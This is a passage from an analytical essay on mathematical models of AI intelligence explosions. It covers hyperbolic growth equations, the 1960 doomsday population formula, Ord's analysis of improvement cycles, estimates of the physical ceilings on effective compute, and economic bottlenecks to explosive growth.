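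Solomonoff's model, in which infinitely many doublings fit into four years, is the case where r is 2. The 26th doubling would take about two seconds, in which machines would have to design a faster chip, manufacture it and start running on it.

Moravec (1999), in *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, reached the same result from a different starting point. He let W stand for the world's knowledge and V for computing power, and assumed that each addition to knowledge multiplies computing power, so that V = e^W. If a fixed number of people add to knowledge at a steady pace, V grows exponentially, as in Moore's law. If computers do the work, knowledge grows at a rate proportional to V, which leads to

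dV/dt = V².

This is again the case where r is 2. Moravec then modeled people and computers working together. The resulting curve looks like an ordinary exponential while people do most of the work, but it still reaches infinity.

Moravec thought that V = e^W was "surely too optimistic", because new knowledge often makes older knowledge obsolete, and searching a larger stock of knowledge takes more computing. When he tried weaker assumptions, he found that knowledge still becomes infinite in a finite time with V = W², but grows only exponentially with V = W. He was surprised that the boundary lay between two such modest-looking formulas, and he found the cases between them hard to analyse. The solution above covers most of these cases, since any power of W greater than the first makes knowledge infinite in a finite time. It doesn't cover functions that grow faster than W but more slowly than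 every higher power.

### The population equation of 1960

A hyperbolic curve once fitted real data very well. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, collected 24 estimates of the world's population, from the time of Christ to 1958. Most animals compete more as their numbers rise, so crowding slows their growth. Von Foerster, a physicist, and his two co-authors proposed that people are different because they communicate and form coalitions against nature, so a larger population might grow faster. They fitted the formula

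N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − t)^0.99,

where N is the number of people and t is the year. It deviated from the 24 estimates by about 7% on average. Because the exponent is close to 1, the population doubles every time the years remaining fall by half, and r is about 2, as in Solomonoff's model. The formula gives infinity at 2026.87, which is Friday 13 November 2026. The margin of error was five and a half years.

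The fit seemed stable. Von Foerster and colleagues calculated that Charlemagne could have predicted the date to within 300 years from the evidence of his own time, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. They also ran the formula backwards for fun and got a population of one 200 billion years ago, long before the universe existed.

The table compares the formula with rounded mid-year United Nations population estimates. The last figure is for autumn 2026 and comes from a Slovenian news report, 24ur's *Konec sveta bo nastopil 13. novembra 2026*.

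| Year | Formula (billions) | Actual (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1975 | 3.6 | 4.1 |
| 1990 | 5.1 | 5.3 |
| 2000 | 7.0 | 6.2 |
| 2010 | 11.2 | 7.0 |
| 2020 | 28.6 | 7.9 |
| November 2026 | Infinite | About 8.3 |

SciTechDaily's *Scientists Predicted Humanity Would End on November 13, 2026* (2026) reports that the formula outperformed most demographers in the 1970s and 1980s, and that the population began to fall behind it around 1993. Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, writes that the population was still ahead of the curve in 1994, and Mokslas plius' *End of the world in 2026?* puts the break around 2000. These dates are compatible because the population fell below the curve in the mid-1990s and the gap was obvious a few years later. The formula predicted that the world would pass 8.3 billion people in 2004.

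Último Segundo's *Estudo de 1960 previu o fim do mundo em 13 de novembro* (2026) explains the model's failure by drawing on the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen and the demographer Dean Spears. The growth rate peaked in the early 1960s, just after the prediction appeared. The boom had come mainly from falling death rates, especially among children, and those could fall only so far. Parents then chose to have fewer children, and the birth rate is now less than half what it was in 1960. Mokslas plius suggests instead that the model failed because it left out finite resources. That explanation is probably wrong, since food supply per person was rising when the population stopped following the model's curve, and nobody had run out of room.

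Even if parents had kept wanting large families, biology would soon afterwards have stopped the population from following the curve to infinity. The formula's growth rate is 0.99 divided by the number of years left before it reaches infinity, which passes 4% a year in 2002 and 15% in 2020. National populations have rarely grown by more than about 4% a year through births alone, because children take years to grow up and have children of their own.

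In *1960*, Alexander (2019) describes the failure as a broken feedback loop. More people produced more inventions, which supported more people, until population growth slowed and economic growth no longer produced inventors as fast. AI might repair the loop by letting money buy systems that do research. That would remove one obstacle to accelerating growth, but r might still be lower than it was for population.

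David Roodman fitted a similar equation to the economy in a 2020 report for the foundation Open Philanthropy, *Modeling the Human Trajectory*. He used estimates of total world output over about 12,000 years and included random shocks, so his model gives a range of possible paths. The fit gave an r of roughly 1.5 and a median date of 2047 for reaching infinity. He thought this showed that the steady growth of recent decades might not last, but he didn't take it as a forecast. When he added natural resources that an economy can use up, the model could also produce a collapse.

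The early figures in such a series are little better than guesses. The equation also requires the world's growth rate to keep rising, and it hasn't risen for about half a century. Erdil and Besiroglu accept that economists disagree about how well models of gradual acceleration fit the distant past. They think the recent pause fits the theory, because if people produce ideas, slower population growth should slow output growth.

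### Ord's growth without infinity

In the equation with Aʳ, all growth faster than an exponential leads to infinity. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* shows that this is a peculiarity of the equation. Suppose instead that A grows at a rate f(A), where f can be any function that stays positive. Gaining a small amount dA takes a time dA/f(A), so climbing all the way to infinity takes

t* = ∫ dA/f(A), from A₀ to infinity.

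Capability becomes infinite in finite time only if this integral is finite, and for f(A) = A log A it is infinite. If B = log A, then dB/dt = B, so B grows exponentially and capability grows as the exponential of an exponential. Capability therefore overtakes every ordinary exponential but is finite at every date. The function A log A is one of those that Moravec couldn't classify, and Kurzweil preferred it because it avoids infinity.

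Ord considers a growth rate of A log A plausible. For example, A might be the number of AI researchers, each contributing in proportion to the logarithm of how many colleagues they have. But he admits that when improvement is continuous, this kind of growth occurs only in a very narrow range of equations. If the rate is even A(log A)^1.01, A reaches infinity in finite time, and a slight tendency for ideas to get harder to find would make growth slower than exponential.

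Improvement isn't continuous, however. When a microphone picks up its own loudspeaker, the sound has to cross the room before the system can amplify it again. At a distance of 30 metres, the volume would rise in steps of about a tenth of a second. AI also improves in cycles, because developers have to design and train a system before it can help with its successor. If Aₙ is the capability after n cycles, then

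Aₙ₊₁ = Aₙ + f(Aₙ).

If every cycle takes the same time, capability can't reach infinity by any date, however fast f grows, because only a finite number of cycles will have finished by then, each adding a finite amount. With f(A) = A², capability reaches infinity in the continuous equation, but here it grows only as an exponential of an exponential. Growth in this setting is normally faster than exponential but still finite.

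Capability can again become infinite in a finite time if the cycles get shorter. Ord proves that this happens only if the cycles' total length is finite and the total gain is infinite. Large gains can't make up for cycles that shorten too slowly. Suppose that the nth cycle takes 1/n of a year and multiplies A by 2^A. Capability still never becomes infinite, because the cycle lengths, 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ..., have no finite sum. If the nth cycle instead takes 1/n^1.01 of a year and adds only 1/n to A, capability becomes infinite after about 101 years.

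Moravec had found the same threshold in 2003. If the nth generation of machines is n times as fast as the first, the total time for all the cycles is infinite. If it is n² times as fast, the total is finite, about 3.3 years when the first cycle takes two years.

This makes some alarming measurements less conclusive than they look. If capability grew by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after, and the pattern continued, it would grow as e^(0.05t²), where t is in months, which never becomes infinite. A modeller who knew only the equation with Aʳ would infer a hyperbola from the same three figures. Doubling times can even shrink towards zero while the cycles stay the same length, since each cycle may contain more doublings than the last. Ord therefore suggests that governments require AI companies to report how long their cycles take.

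### A minimum cycle time and a ceiling

Ord thinks it very unlikely that cycles can become arbitrarily short. An AI can rewrite the software around a model in seconds, but if the model stays the same, those improvements will soon run out. Longer processes, such as training a new model, probably have some minimum time too. Once cycles reach that minimum, capability grows linearly if each cycle adds a fixed amount, and exponentially if each adds a fixed percentage.

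He considers the exponential case quite plausible. Progress would start at the pace of human researchers. As AI took over their work, the cycles would shorten and growth would be faster than exponential. Once the cycles reached their minimum length, growth would settle into a much steeper exponential than the original one. Finally it would level off near a ceiling, making the whole curve look like a stretched S.

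Solomonoff's model can illustrate this. Suppose that each doubling takes at least a week and that the ceiling is 13 orders of magnitude above the starting point, or 44 doublings, rounded up. The first doubling takes two years, the second takes one year, and so on, down to about 11 days for the seventh. Together these seven take just under four years and make the machines 128 times as capable. The eighth would take less than six days, so the one-week minimum applies from there on. The remaining 37 doublings take 37 weeks, or about eight and a half months, and add the other eleven orders of magnitude. The machines reach the ceiling after about four years and eight months.

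The table shows what happens with other numbers. Each entry is the time in years from the start to the ceiling.

| Shortest possible doubling | Ceiling 6 orders of magnitude up | Ceiling 13 orders of magnitude up | Ceiling 33 orders of magnitude up |
|---|---|---|---|
| One day | 4.0 | 4.1 | 4.3 |
| One week | 4.2 | 4.7 | 5.9 |
| One month | 5.1 | 7.1 | 12.6 |
| Three months | 7.8 | 13.8 | 30.3 |
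| One year | 21 | 45 | 111 |

With a minimum doubling time of one week, raising the ceiling from 6 to 33 orders of magnitude adds less than two years. Raising the minimum from a week to a year, with the ceiling at 13, adds about 40 years. This is because a ceiling ten times higher requires only three or four more doublings, but a minimum ten times longer makes each later doubling take ten times as long. The minimum therefore affects the speed of takeoff much more than the ceiling does. The ceiling determines how capable the machines are at the end.

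When the minimum is short, the early doublings take most of the time. In the original example, the first two take three of the four years and eight months, so the length of the first doubling is the best guide to the length of that takeoff. The example's least realistic assumption is probably that every later cycle still doubles capability, up to the ceiling.

A takeoff can be dangerous without following any of these curves. Ord points out that if AI made research ten times as fast and changed nothing else, people would have to deal with a decade of progress every year.

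### Estimates of the ceiling

The figure of 13 orders of magnitude comes from *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?*, a Forethought research note by Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025). The note measures the room for improvement in effective compute, which is computation adjusted for how well the software uses it. If better software does the same job with a tenth of the operations, effective compute has grown tenfold.

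In their estimate for software, they assume that a person learns everything they know with about 10²⁴ operations and that GPT-6, then a future model, would train on 10²⁹. If operations in each were equally useful, the model would learn five orders of magnitude less efficiently than a person. They argue that software could also learn more efficiently than people do, because people spend little of their lives in concentrated study, learn from poor material and have brains shaped by biological constraints. They guess that these factors add another 4 to 12 orders of magnitude, for a total of 9 to 17, with a midpoint of 13.

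This is a very rough estimate. A brain doing 10¹⁵ operations per second would perform 10²⁴ in 30 years, but Carlsmith's range for the brain extends a hundredfold either way, so the starting point alone could be off by that much. The range for improvement on human learning is wider still, and there is no superhuman learner to check it against. But in the example with a one-week minimum, going from 9 orders of magnitude to 17 changes the length of takeoff by only about six months.

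Davidson and colleagues expect the present kind of chip to improve by about two orders of magnitude, based on the estimate of roughly 200-fold by Ho and colleagues. Reaching the Landauer limit would give an improvement of about six orders of magnitude. They assume that an operation on 8-bit numbers erases about ten bits, so a joule could power 3 × 10¹⁹ operations at that limit, compared with about 10¹³ today. Reversible computing might go further.

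They base their estimate for chip production mainly on energy. They estimate that AI uses 0.1 to 0.3% of the world's electricity, and think this share could grow a hundredfold. Solar power on Earth could multiply humanity's energy supply by about 3,000. Together these would allow 300,000-fold growth, or about five orders of magnitude, and collecting the Sun's whole output would add nine more.

The figure of five orders of magnitude for Earth looks too high, and may be two or three. Three thousand times humanity's present power is 60,000 terawatts, about a third of all the sunlight that reaches the planet. Capturing that much would mean covering most of the land and sea with very efficient panels. AI's share of electricity was also nearer 1.5% by 2026, according to Nachtrieb and Smith's figures, which removes roughly another order of magnitude.

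The estimates add up to 13 orders of magnitude for an explosion in software alone, 19 if AI also improves chip design, and 24 if it also builds more chips on Earth. Using all the Sun's energy raises the total to 33. Davidson and colleagues call the work a rough research note and say they are less confident than usual in its methods and conclusions. They also set aside human constraints and warn that progress could slow long before it reaches a physical limit.

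The minimum cycle time would vary greatly between these kinds of progress. Even if automated factories could double the number of chips every year, five orders of magnitude of growth would take about 17 years, and all fourteen would take about 47. The highest of these ceilings would therefore also take the longest to reach.

### Why physical limits may not matter this century

Erdil and Besiroglu think fundamental physical limits would be very unlikely to prevent explosive growth this century if AI automated most work. They calculate that machines on Earth could perform 10⁴⁰ operations a year. Simulating one worker would take about 10²³ operations a year, so this would be enough for 10¹⁷ workers, about ten million times the present population.

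The estimate assumes chips nearly a thousand times as efficient as the B200, running on all the sunlight that reaches the Earth. But Erdil and Besiroglu's argument doesn't require the estimate to be accurate. At the B200's efficiency, the same sunlight would still power more than 10,000 simulated workers for every living person. If each simulated worker also used as much energy as a person does today, they find that the workforce could still grow by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000.

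They take shortages of land and energy more seriously. Towns and buildings cover about 1.5 million of the Earth's 100 million square kilometres of habitable land. If land use had to grow in proportion to output, output could grow only about a hundredfold. At 30% a year, the threshold for explosive growth, that would take a little under 18 years.

This shows that limited land wouldn't prevent explosive growth from starting, but might soon end it. Energy would allow growth to last longer, but if energy use rose in proportion to output, growth of 30% a year would still require all the sunlight that reaches Earth in about 35 years, within a human lifetime.

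Erdil and Besiroglu also try to allow for bottlenecks that nobody has thought of. Economic growth has sped up by about one and a half orders of magnitude since the invention of farming, and by their count it has met one serious bottleneck in that time, slowing population growth. A simple statistical rule then gives a 40% chance that another will appear before growth speeds up tenfold. They settle on a lower probability after looking at particular candidates. A rule based on a single past event is weak evidence, but hardly anyone foresaw why the last acceleration would end.

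### Diminishing returns before the ceiling

Critics of the idea of an explosion can accept all these calculations and say that progress will slow down much earlier. Ord sets out a model from growth economics that makes the issue precise. If L is the amount of research labour, then

dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1−β),

where δ is a constant. The exponent λ is at most 1 and allows for researchers who duplicate one another's work. A positive β means that ideas get harder to find as knowledge accumulates. With a fixed number of human researchers, growth is always slower than exponential.

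If AI does the research, A can measure the efficiency of its software. The amount of labour is then the number of computers, C, multiplied by A. Substituting CA for L gives

dA/dt = δC^λ A^(1+λ−β),

so r is 1 + λ − β. Better software adds researchers, and growth accelerates if the benefit of the extra researchers outweighs the growing difficulty of finding ideas.

A small change in that balance can lengthen the climb from decades to centuries. Suppose the first doubling takes two years, the ceiling is 13 orders of magnitude up, and there is no minimum cycle time. If λ is 0.8 and β is 0.7, r is 1.1 and the climb takes about 28 years. If β is 0.9 instead, r is 0.9 and the climb takes about 530 years. It takes 86 years if r is exactly 1, and four years in Solomonoff's model. Economists can't measure the exponents accurately enough to tell whether r is 0.9 or 1.1, and the exponents might change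 during the climb. The returns to research therefore matter at least as much as the minimum cycle time, and much more than the exact height of the ceiling.

Erdil and Besiroglu argue that the evidence favours acceleration for the economy as a whole. They use an estimate by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues of how much harder ideas are getting to find in the United States. It implies that doubling research effort eventually raises productivity by about 25%. If AI workers let an economy double all its other inputs as well, output would rise to about two and a half times its previous level. Growth would still not slow down even if doubling those inputs directly raised output by only about 60%. But the estimate comes from a period when people did the research, and applying it to an economy many orders of magnitude larger is a big extrapolation.

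The forecaster Theodore Modis objected on more general grounds, in essays such as *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* (2012). He argued that natural growth follows S-curves, and that people mistake the early part of an S-curve for endless exponential growth. World population is a good example of this. But knowing that growth follows an S-curve doesn't tell us where its ceiling is. In the standard S-curve, the growth rate has fallen by only a tenth when the quantity reaches a tenth of its ceiling. If the ceiling were 13 orders of magnitude above the starting level, growth would look exponential for about 40 of the 43 doublings. Modis's argument is convincing against infinite growth, but it gives little indication of how far a takeoff could go.

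Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones objected more specifically in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017) that economic growth may depend less on what machines do well than on essential tasks that are hard to improve. A hospital whose computers become a million times faster can't treat a million times as many patients if a nurse still has to wash each one. As automated work becomes cheap, a larger share of spending goes to the tasks that still need people, and those tasks limit overall growth.

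Erdil and Besiroglu estimate the size of this effect. Suppose machines can do an almost unlimited amount of work on 90% of tasks, and people move to the remaining 10%. If automated work can partly replace human work, output might grow a hundredfold. Under more pessimistic assumptions, with 25% of tasks left to people and little substitution possible, it grows only eightfold. Eightfold growth within eight years would still count as explosive, but over 40 years it would be about 5% a year. Such bottlenecks could therefore end an economic explosion many orders of magnitude below any physical ceiling. They would matter less for a software explosion, which can happen inside an AI company while hospitals operate much as before.

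### How an explosion looks from inside

An explosion in computing speed may not make minds more intelligent. In *Can Intelligence Explode?*, Hutter (2012) imagines a society of minds living in a computer simulation. If better hardware speeds up the minds and their surroundings equally, the inhabitants notice nothing, because every clock in their world speeds up too. They would notice only if they could see the outside world, which would seem to slow down. If the computer's speed grew hyperbolically, they could live through an infinite future while a finite time passed outside. Hutter suggests that people outside would see the society speed up until its activity became incomprehensible and perhaps looked like random noise.

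Adding inhabitants instead of speeding them up wouldn't make any individual cleverer either. It might make the society as a whole more intelligent, as an ant colony seems to be cleverer than an ant, but Hutter sees no reason to assume that the society's intelligence would keep growing without limit.

Hutter also considers whether intelligence has a maximum. In noughts and crosses, nobody can play better than a perfect player, however fast their computer. Perfect play exists in chess too, although machines may never have the resources to achieve it. Hutter and Shane Legg had proposed measuring intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, on a scale from 0 to 1. If a machine's score rises steadily to 1, the score stays finite, but 1/(1 − score) goes to infinity at the same moment, so whether the equation has an infinity can depend on the choice of scale. Hutter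 thinks people are probably far below the maximum, in which case a machine could become vastly more intelligent than they are without any infinity, but he admits he can't rule out the opposite.

Ord has a similar worry about effective compute. Much recent progress has come from training on problems whose answers a computer can check. Even with unlimited computing power, a system trained with current methods might do poorly on tasks whose results are hard to score. An explosion in efficiency would then not produce a machine that is better than people at everything.

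In a passage that Hutter quotes, Yudkowsky writes that computing speed doubles every two subjective years of work. The machines doing the research in Solomonoff's model would therefore experience the doublings at regular intervals, while people would see them come faster and faster.

This changes if each doubling takes at least a week in the outside world. After seven doublings, the researchers think 128 times as fast as at the start, so a week feels like two and a half years. After twenty, it feels like about 20,000 years. People outside would still see the machines double in speed every week, but the researchers would wait longer and longer for each new chip.
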